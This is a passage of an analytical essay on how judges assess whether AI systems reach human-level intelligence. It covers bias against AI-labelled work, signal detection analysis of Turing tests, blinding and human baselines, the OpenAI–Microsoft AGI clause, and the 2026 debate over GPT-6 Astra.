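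This answers critics who define intelligence in biological terms, but not everyone who cares about process. Richardson and colleagues hold that intelligence lies in trying, failing and revising. A machine could do all three, so their requirement doesn't rule machines out in advance, and testers can check whether a machine meets it.

### Inflated humans and fair comparisons

Even a judge who accepts any method can set the bar too high. Buckner introduced the word "anthropofabulation" in a 2013 paper on comparisons between species. It means defining psychological terms by the human case while also exaggerating how well humans do.

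Chollet notes that people struggle to plan more than a few years ahead or to multiply ten-digit numbers. He adds that they are very good at finding the shortest route around a few points, but do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest. A judge who rejects a machine because its ten-year plans are unreliable may be asking for something few people could do.

The obvious way to avoid this mistake is to compare the model's score with human scores. The students who answered Jones and colleagues' two-choice questions did no better than guessing. A model that got 60% would have beaten them, but a judge who assumed that educated people get nearly all such questions right would think it had done poorly. Most of the benchmark articles that Bean's group reviewed gave no human baseline, so judges often can only imagine how well people would do.

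Firestone argues that a fair comparison would make the same allowance for machines that psychologists make for infants, whose clumsiness can hide what they know. Lampinen made a similar allowance when he gave language models worked examples before testing them on nested sentences.

A comparison can be unfair even when the conditions are identical. In the disputed tests of analogies with a shuffled alphabet, both people and models had to keep track of positions in the alphabet. People could look back at the shuffled letters, so keeping track probably hindered them less than it did the models. A fair test would make everything except the ability under test about equally hard for both. Testers can only approximate this, since nobody knows in advance what a model will find hard.

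### Work labelled as AI-made

Judges may also mark work down simply because they believe a machine made it. Researchers test this by keeping the work the same and changing what people believe about its origin.

*Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (Agudo, Arrese and colleagues, 2022) compared people who thought that an artist was human with people who thought that the artist was an AI. The "human" artist's work aroused more emotion (an average rating of 4.09 against 3.17, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations), and people credited that artist with more sensitivity (5.84 against 4.03, or 0.68 standard deviations). It made no significant difference whether they thought the human artist was a man or a woman. The difference in sensitivity ratings is larger but is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who doubts that an AI feels anything has a good reason to rate its sensitivity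 lower.

Research on writing comes closer to testing how people judge ability. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people rated identical articles as less competent and less trustworthy when labelled as machine-written. In another experiment it cites, people found a language model's arguments less convincing once they knew the source.

For their own experiment, Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells the same trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in each. The 556 human participants compared Queneau's version with GPT-4's in five styles and chose the better match for each style. One group saw no author labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

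| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4's version, no labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Chose GPT-4's version, correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Chose GPT-4's version, swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Bias (swapped minus correct) | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |
| Cohen's $h$ (95% confidence interval) | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) | 0.70 (0.62 to 0.78) |

Cohen's $h$ measures the distance between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

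$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the bias was fairly small in people and close to large in the models.

The 13.7 points combine a penalty and a bonus. Compared with having no labels, GPT-4's version lost 7.5 points when people knew an AI had written it and gained 6.2 when they thought a person had. The 7.5-point loss is the better estimate of how much an honest label lowers a machine's score. Some of that loss may reflect respect for a famous author, since the labels named Queneau. Haverals and Martin tried plainer labels only on the language models, so this explanation remains open for people.

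People seemed to rely less on the label when they could check the work. One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". GPT-4 used the letter nine times. Its version was chosen by 12 of 31 people when the labels were correct, but by only 6 of 33 when the label credited a human. These groups are small, but the difference is the opposite of the general bias.

People can give a machine's poem or painting a lower rating without doubting the machine's general intelligence. Readers may prefer human poetry because they care about the poet's life or intentions, and still believe that the machine is extremely clever. The bias also may not extend to other kinds of task. Haverals and Martin cite research in which people trusted algorithms more for objective forecasts and less for matters of taste, so on some tests a machine label might even raise a machine's rating.

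The effect on a broad test would depend on how much of it was marked subjectively. Quill, the imaginary program from the first section, scored 60 for its letter of condolence and averaged 64 over five tests. Suppose markers' grades for the letter have a standard deviation of 15 points, and labelling the letter as machine-written lowers them by 0.35 standard deviations, the same as the drop in emotional response to the artwork. The letter then loses about 5 points and the average falls to about 63, which is still a pass. If all five tests were letters and poems, Quill's average would fall below 60.

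### The bias in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models, so a bias in the graders could lower machines' scores with no human judge involved. All 13 models in Haverals and Martin's experiment were more biased than people, with $h$ ranging from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The pattern was the same when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they were "an award-winning AI" and "a human". In a larger experiment, 14 models wrote their own versions of the exercises and judged all the versions. Across 17,596 judgements, the bias was 25.8 points ($h$ = 0.52).

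The models' stated reasons also changed with the labels. Queneau's translator had written the Cockney exercise in heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4 mostly added slang. When the labels were correct, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs, and one praised the translation's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". When the labels were swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs, and another model called the translation "nearly incomprehensible". They were also more lenient towards GPT-4's faulty lipogram when the label credited a human, choosing it in 23 of 36 runs, compared with 11 of 38 when the label was correct. The models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may be justifications rather than the real causes of the choices.

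Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice from their training text, and that later training on human preferences taught them to defer to people. Their explanation is plausible but untested. They ran the experiment in the spring of 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* found less evidence that openly available models rate machines' abilities poorly. The models rated a human above an AI system on intrinsic worth and emotional perceptiveness, and the AI system above the human on productivity. Only the difference in intrinsic worth held up across the main checks.

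## Procedures that reduce judges' bias

A good procedure helps judges distinguish machines that deserve credit for intelligence from programs like ELIZA that do not. Telling judges to be more sceptical would lower the credit they give to both. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well judges make such distinctions, separately from any general leaning towards yes or no.

### Ability and leaning

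Signal detection theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of how human each witness seems and answers "human" whenever that impression exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that impressions of humans and impressions of machines follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two averages measures how well the judge can tell people from machines, and the position of the threshold measures the judge's leaning towards answering "human" or "machine". A credulous judge and a suspicious one may therefore have the same ability and differ only in their thresholds.

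Write $H$ for the rate at which judges call humans human and $F$ for the rate at which they call machines human. The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

If judges can't tell humans from machines at all, $d'$ is 0. If their threshold lies midway between the two averages, $c$ is 0. A negative $c$ means they lean towards answering "human", and a positive $c$ means they lean towards "machine".

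In the two-party Turing test that Jones and colleagues published as a preprint in 2024, judges called humans human 67% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time. These rates convert to 0.44 and 0.10, so

$$d' = 0.44 - 0.10 = 0.34, \qquad c = -\frac{0.44 + 0.10}{2} = -0.27$$

The judges were slightly able to distinguish GPT-4 from people, and they leaned towards answering "human". The rates at which they judged GPT-4 and people to be human differed by a statistically significant amount, so the ability is probably real, but its size is uncertain. GPT-4's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 63%, and that uncertainty alone allows a $d'$ between about 0.11 and 0.59.

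The judges' leaning can determine whether a machine reaches a pass mark of 50%. The table shows how judges with the same $d'$ of 0.34 would answer if their thresholds differed.

| Judges' leaning | Humans called human | Machine called human |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "human" ($c$ = −0.27) | 67% | 54% |
| None ($c$ = 0) | 57% | 43% |
| Towards "machine" ($c$ = 0.5) | 37% | 25% |

The value of $c$ also depends on which machine the judges met. ELIZA's 22% gives a $d'$ of 1.21 and a $c$ of 0.17, a lean towards "machine". The midpoint moved because ELIZA seems much less human than GPT-4. The judges hadn't become more suspicious, since they got their witnesses at random and didn't know which kind they had. If the groups were about equal in size, judges answered "human" in roughly 48% of all games, although only a quarter of the witnesses were human. They may have assumed that half would be.

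When Jones and colleagues repeated the test with students, judges identified humans as human 71% of the time and GPT-4o as human 77% of the time, which gives a $d'$ of −0.19 and a $c$ of −0.65. The negative $d'$ means GPT-4o seemed slightly more human than the people did, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

This analysis works because the experimenters know which witnesses are human. People don't agree on whether a given system is intelligent, so nobody can calculate $d'$ for judgements of intelligence in general. Testers can still include a few cases that hardly anyone would dispute, such as ELIZA, and check whether the judges get those right.

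### Choosing between two witnesses

When a judge has to pick the human from two witnesses, the threshold no longer matters, because a judge who finds everybody convincing adds the same amount to both impressions. Under the same assumptions, the difference between the two impressions has a mean of $d'$ and a variance of 2, so the probability of picking the human is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

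where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a rate. For a $d'$ of 0.34 this is about 59%, so GPT-4 would win about 41% of its games. A judge could still favour whichever witness is on the left, but testers can cancel that by placing witnesses at random.

A forced choice doesn't correct a judge's mistaken idea of what people are like. A judge who believes that people use slang tends to favor a machine that uses it over a person who writes formally. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, judges picked the human over GPT-4.5 with its persona only 27% of the time, which corresponds to a $d'$ of −0.87. Guessing would have produced a $d'$ near 0, so these judges noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and people but usually took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

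### Blinding

Blinding to authorship means hiding from judges who or what produced the work. It removes both the penalty for an AI label and any extra credit for a famous product name. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the label penalty was 7.5 points for GPT-4's stories. Testers also have to hide indirect clues. Jones and colleagues delayed each machine's messages according to their length, because a long reply that arrived instantly would have revealed that a machine wrote it.

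Even when authorship is hidden, a judge can recognise a machine's prose by its style and mark it down as if it were labelled. Testers can check for this by asking judges at the end to guess who wrote each piece. Even perfect blinding does not remove a judge's preference for fluent or confident writing. Blinding also works only for separate pieces of work, mixed in with work by people. Anyone deciding whether a named system is human-level already knows that it is a machine, though blind markers could grade its essays and someone else could compare the totals with the criterion.

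A different kind of blinding keeps the answers from the questioner. A questioner who didn't know the answers couldn't have given the horse Clever Hans any cues. An examiner who knows the answers can also give cues to a language model, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" only when it is wrong.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Jones and colleagues preregistered their experiment by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. Their rule was that GPT-4 would pass if judges detected ELIZA, but not GPT-4, more often than chance. GPT-4 passed. If the researchers had chosen a rule after seeing the results, a sceptic could have required the 67% pass rate that humans achieved, and an enthusiast could have accepted 30%.

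Preregistration also makes it harder to leave out failed predictions. Two of the five predictions in this experiment failed. GPT-4 did not do significantly better than the older GPT-3.5, which judges called human 50% of the time, and judges who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate than the rest.

A fixed criterion protects against both the AI effect and a developer who lowers the bar after a disappointing result, but the criterion may still be a bad one. Burden points out that two systems that both score 99% may differ in ability if the test can't separate strong performers, a problem that fixing the pass mark early wouldn't solve. If nobody could change the criterion for decades, people would also have to keep using a proxy they had found to be bad, as chess was. A sensible compromise might be to list in advance the discoveries that would justify a change, such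 as proof that the questions had leaked.

### Several judges

Quill, the imaginary program, failed when a different marker graded its letter. Using several judges makes a verdict depend less on any one person. Suppose each judge's error consists of a bias $b$ that all the judges share and an individual error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average of $n$ judges then has

$$\text{bias} = b, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

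Nine judges cut the individual error to a third and leave the shared bias exactly as it was.

Researchers usually check how far judges agree, and the plain percentage can be misleading. Imagine two judges who each call 80% of answers competent. If they gave their verdicts at random, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

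$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the two judges actually agree on 84% of answers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Bean's reviewers reached about this level when they coded articles on benchmarks.

High agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, since people who share a mistaken belief will agree. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 73% of the time. But if each is right only 27% of the time, like the judges who faced GPT-4.5, the majority is right about 7% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

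Training can raise agreement in a way that conceals this problem. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes raters who all had or were studying for a master's degree or doctorate. They first scored a practice dialogue, and only those whose scores were close to the standard answers could continue to the experiment. This keeps out careless raters, but it also selects people who agree with whoever wrote the standard answers, so any mistake in those answers may spread to the whole group.

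### Adversarial questioning

Judges can also try to expose a machine through questioning instead of waiting for it to make a mistake. This should help most against the ELIZA effect, which undemanding conversation encourages. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) suggests that judges may do worse when they cannot ask questions. In that experiment, people who only read transcripts of other judges' conversations rated GPT-4 as human more often than they did the real humans. Judges in the live two-party games rated the real humans as human more often than GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the transcripts came from only a sample of the games.

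Some questions seem to help judges more than others. In the 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, judges were right 78% of the time when they asked about logic or mathematics, 75% when they asked about human experiences, and 80% when they accused the witness of being an AI. Judges may have made the accusation because they had already worked out the answer, so the questions did not necessarily make them more accurate. A question's usefulness can also change over time. In Jones and Bergen's later three-party test, questions about human experiences were among the least useful.

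It is unclear whether experts make better interrogators. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen found that players who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, detected AI more accurately. Their data came from a public online game, where keen players chose to keep playing. The preregistered experiment the following year found no benefit from knowledge of language models, and it couldn't test the effect of practice because each judge played only once.

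Without a human comparison, adversarial questioning can replace judges' excessive generosity with a standard that few humans would meet. *PICon* (2026) proposes a method for interrogating chatbots that play a persona, over several turns, to measure how consistent their answers are. It includes interviews with 63 people for comparison, since people aren't perfectly consistent either.

### The quality of human baselines

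Testing humans under the same conditions as the machine guards against overestimating what people can do. Judges recognised real people as human only 67% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that this rate falls as judges come to expect more of AI, because a convincing witness could then be a person or a machine. A human score from an older experiment may therefore be a poor comparison for a new machine.

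Identical test conditions can still include an obstacle that affects only one side. Voudouris and colleagues describe tests in which an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, and then showed that it was empty. Dogs often failed to look behind the screen, and researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Researchers later found that the container had distracted the dogs, and several other kinds of test suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Language models face a similar obstacle in arithmetic, because they read text in chunks and may treat "100" as a single symbol. They do much better on sums with large numbers when researchers reduce this problem. Using several different tests of the same ability makes it less likely that one such obstacle will determine the result.

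The results also depend on how many people take the test and how the researchers find them. The *PICon* researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. The sample grew in five waves from 20 to 63 people, mostly in their twenties to forties, with a disproportionate number of Koreans. The researchers stopped when the averages had settled, which they checked by comparing the whole sample after each wave with the whole sample before it. This is a weak check because the two samples overlap. In the last comparison, the average for the ten newcomers would have had to differ from the average for the other 53 by more than two standard deviations to produce a significant result. A stable average also shows only that adding more people of the same sort wouldn't change it much, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample has limited demographic reach.

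Even a random sample of 63 people can be too small to place a system on DeepMind's levels, which are based on percentiles. If the system outscored 57 of them, or 90%, it might outscore anywhere from about 81% to 96% of the population they came from.

Bonuses for correct answers seem to improve people's accuracy modestly. *ChatBench* (2025), which compares how people answer benchmark questions alone and with a chatbot, reports one pilot with bonuses and one without. Accuracy was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 combinations of question set, model and way of answering. The researchers had worried that bonuses would tempt people to look up answers on Google or ChatGPT, which would have invalidated the human scores, but they saw no evidence of this. Only nine of the 27 combinations involved people working alone, so the pilots are weak evidence about how bonuses affect unaided human performance.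 If the effect is real, an experiment without bonuses slightly understates what people can do and makes AI look better by comparison.

Readers can allow for such weaknesses only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Developers who use a human baseline must state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions, and any differences from the model's test. Developers without one must explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or impractical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the standard and found noticeable gaps. The developers couldn't have followed the standard, which came out that August, but the comparison shows that such details were often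 missing.

### An expert panel in a contract

Developers have a stake in the verdict on their own systems, so an obvious remedy is to have independent experts decide. OpenAI and Microsoft planned to do this under the agreement whose AGI clause could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI and Microsoft's original 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once an independent panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if the panel verified AGI before those rights expired in 2030.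 Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032 either way.

OpenAI therefore stood to save money by declaring AGI early, and the panel was a check on that temptation. But the announcement mentions only verifying a declaration by OpenAI, so the panel apparently had no power to raise the matter if OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet about it.

The companies' announcement doesn't name the panel's members or say how many there would be, who would choose them, what evidence they would see or how they would settle a disagreement. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't disclosed the criteria either, and that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, showed no shared definition of AGI in a joint podcast. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition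 and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved AGI were unchanged, but they didn't say whether the definition was the 2019 wording, the profit figure from 2023 or something else.

Under the 2019 wording, even disinterested experts would have had to decide what counts as "most" economically valuable work. Independence protects against self-interest, but experts still need a criterion they can apply. If a panel had to invent one after OpenAI's declaration, it would have known which verdict each choice favoured.

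The companies replaced these terms in April 2026, six months after announcing the panel. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments will end in 2030 and are now capped in total, while Microsoft's licence to models and products will end in 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's statement does not mention AGI or the panel, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the clause was gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) said that the panel no longer existed.

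That reading is almost certainly right, because with fixed dates a panel has nothing to decide about the payments or the licence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported it in September 2026 when he told reporters that the term AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

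## The dispute of 2026 over whether human-level AI has arrived

In February 2026, while the AGI clause still bound Microsoft and OpenAI, philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argued in Nature that AGI already existed. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "The evidence is clear", was a comment article, not a peer-reviewed research paper, and answered most objections in a few sentences. Critics replied in Nature and on philosophy blogs, and in September two technology executives made a similar claim about a newer model.

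### The argument in Nature

Chen and colleagues informally define a general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they work from clear cases. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, these include people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however good they are at sums. General intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas.

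According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, Chen and colleagues say a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every task, working like a human brain or being superintelligent. They note that even experts have gaps in their own fields and that nobody masters every task.

Dropping the requirement of universal mastery probably affects the verdict most. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in all ten of their domains, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage was enough to disqualify it. A judge applying an "almost all" standard could treat the same weakness as an exception, and without a threshold, an exception could be any size.

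Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they associate with the Turing test. The expert level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that leading language models have reached the first two levels and that the third is unnecessary, because few people reach it either.

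The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what one observes. People infer each other's intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head to check for understanding, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues think that fairness requires judging machines the same way, and that any stricter standard shows anthropocentric bias.

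The argument assumes that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside Gopnik's view that there is no such thing. They think Turing would have agreed with their assumption, but the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts it. He points out on Daily Nous that Turing's 1950 paper asks whether machines can think, and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title.

### Their replies to four objections

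Some critics say a general intelligence must have goals of its own. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't start anything unprompted but answer that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that this barely addresses the worry that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals when it meets a new situation. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) put the point more precisely, arguing that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so working out what is worth doing is part of the competence. This seems right, and it follows from Chen and colleagues' own definition, because choosing a problem is a cognitive task that people do all the time. They could still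 count it as one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows. Another commenter cited research in which models set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and suggested that companies don't want products with unpredictable goals of their own.

The reply to the objection that AI lacks a body is weaker. Chen and colleagues argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to demand human motor skills. They could answer that motor skills aren't cognitive tasks, but they would then have to explain where cognition stops. Conner adds that the serious version of the objection is about learning from the environment's feedback, not about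 having limbs. Hawking is a poor example here because he grew up with a healthy body, so his life doesn't show that intelligence can develop without movement.

Models also need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who took a year. This reply assumes that intelligence is skill. By Chollet's measure, the faster learner is more intelligent even if both play equally well. Elisa Freschi thinks the gap shows that babies recognise patterns while models merely accumulate data. The gap alone can't establish that, since two systems might use similar methods with different efficiency.

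The fourth objection is that language models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and cognitive biases, and often state falsehoods just as confidently. The best response came from a commenter on Daily Nous, who wrote that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge is thin, and others could check whether the professor's errors fall there, but a model's errors are unpredictable. Testers can measure this difference by checking whether a system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If models did as well as people on such a test, the objection would be much weaker.

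### What behaviour can show

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. He writes on Daily Nous that a giant look-up table could in principle hold a good answer to everything anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Good output therefore can't be the definition of intelligence.

Such a table could never exist. If ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ possible remarks of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin says the size does not matter because his argument is conceptual, and it does succeed against a purely behavioural definition. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being that large. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

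Maudlin's other argument is stronger. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery was grown, but should look harder after learning that people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, knowing that a speaker is human is relevant evidence, and using it isn't bias. People who give good answers have brains like those of other intelligent people, whereas engineers built language models and trained them on human text.

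Bayes' rule shows how much this background knowledge can matter. Suppose that anyone or anything that understands a subject solves a certain hard problem 90% of the time. A person who doesn't understand it succeeds 1% of the time, but a model that doesn't may succeed 30% of the time because it has trained on similar problems. (All three figures are invented.) The same correct answer then multiplies the odds of understanding by

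$$\frac{0.90}{0.01} = 90 \quad \text{for a person,} \qquad \frac{0.90}{0.30} = 3 \quad \text{for a model}$$

Chen and colleagues can reply that evidence accumulates. Five such successes would multiply the model's odds by $3^5$, or 243, if they were independent. But if one cause, such as training on a vast stock of exam questions, explains all five, the combined factor could be little more than 3. Their case depends less on how many tests the models have passed than on whether the tests rule out different alternative explanations.

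Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as two comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how human minds work and can't explain human behaviour without appealing to intelligence. But engineers know that language models work by statistically optimising the prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without appealing to intelligence, so establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

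That standard seems impossible to meet. Every physical system's behaviour presumably follows from its mechanism, and people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a person solves one. Bergen says of the models, "we do not understand why we were successful." Vannacci has a stronger point in saying that the cases differ, which Maudlin's argument also supports.

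### Benchmarks and generality

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in Nature, and Marcus published a longer version as *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by weakening that definition.

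Their best evidence comes from cases where models score well despite using a bad method. In medical tests by Gu and colleagues, models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that they hadn't been using it. They also became unstable after minor changes to the questions. In a study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote, people and models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was mixed or sparse, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm answers even when the researchers had flagged the uncertainty. This bears on the reply about hallucination, because the models lacked the caution that helps people limit the damage from their errors. Both studies date from 2025, so they don't show how later models would behave.

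Marcus and his co-authors also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learnt to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. The pigeons generalised, but nobody concludes that they could reason about people. Like Dreyfus's argument about the first-step fallacy, this one is weaker against systems that succeed at many tasks.

The economic evidence is the weakest part of the essay. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and firms can be slow to adopt something that works. The essay also criticises people who define AGI in economic terms, so it can't rely heavily on economic results itself.

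They dismiss AI solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems because models found them mainly by searching and recombining known techniques. The researchers behind one set of the solutions largely agreed. In a passage that a reader posted on Leiter Reports, they wrote that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems, and that some earlier AI solutions turned out to be in the literature already.

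### Whether the question has an answer

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues make a mistake before they consider the evidence. He separates the question of what intelligence is from the question of how anyone could tell that a machine has it. The answer to the second depends on the first. Chen and colleagues try to work out the concept from examples, which range from Einstein to imaginary aliens and oracles, rather than stipulate a definition.

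Working from examples is a reasonable method, since people could sort hot things from cold long before physicists defined temperature. It is less helpful when the disputed case differs from all the undisputed ones, as a language model does. The aliens and oracles that seem to fill this gap are imaginary, and readers who don't already think an oracle without goals is generally intelligent have no reason to accept it as an example.

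*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, argues that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. It also warns that "AGI" makes people think of superintelligence or science-fiction robots, even though Chen and colleagues carefully distinguish their claim from such ideas. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a reason to expect such mixed answers. They reject the idea that AI advances along a single line towards and past the human level, and expect it to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others.

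This complaint can go too far. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists who test people have a definition of general intelligence, which the AI debate has largely ignored. Even if intelligence consists of many different abilities, the verdict can be clear when a system is better or worse than people at nearly all of them. A single yes or no is uninformative for the systems of 2026 because their abilities are uneven.

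### Disagreements about facts and about the criterion

Much of the dispute would survive even if everyone agreed about what the models can do.

| Question | Fact or criterion | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can models solve problems unlike any in their training? | Fact | Tests on problems written after training |
| Are they less confident when they are more likely to be wrong? | Fact | Comparing stated confidence with accuracy |
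| Does slow learning count against intelligence? | Criterion | Deciding whether intelligence means skill or learning |
| Must a general intelligence choose its own goals? | Criterion | Deciding which tasks "almost all" must include |
| Does the way a system gets its answers matter? | Criterion | Deciding whether the claim is about output or about a mind |

Whether language models can solve new problems is a factual question, but the answer depends on what counts as new. Several commenters on Leiter Reports said that the models can interpolate between examples they have seen but cannot extrapolate beyond them. Another replied that for systems with so many dimensions, almost any new input counts as extrapolation, and that nobody knows the exact distribution of the training data. Critics who make this claim need to specify a kind of problem they expect models to be unable to solve.

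The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gave an example in which both sides could accept the facts about how language models behave and still disagree about how intelligent they are. He reports that the models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so those reasons are missing from the opinions used to train the models. A commenter asked whether this showed that the models were ignorant rather than unintelligent. Leiter answered that it made them less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing.

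Factual objections also go out of date faster. In February, Franz-Peter Griesmaier cited a benchmark of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, on which the models in the original paper had scored between 2% and 14%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reportedly scored 57.2% with tools.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date the creation of AGI to this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, often faster than people can. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society noted that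 neither statement included a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

On 10 September the Society published its comparison of Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't on a common scale, so the lowest score isn't necessarily the worst performance by human standards. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are stronger evidence of how it compares with humans, because ARC Prize measured them independently and had a human baseline. They also weaken the criticism that language models can't cope with novelty.

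The Society had no results for Astra on some of the older proposals. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a system to produce something that its designers can't explain through its design, a requirement that closely resembles Vannacci's. Other proposed dimensions of general intelligence had no direct evaluation on Astra.

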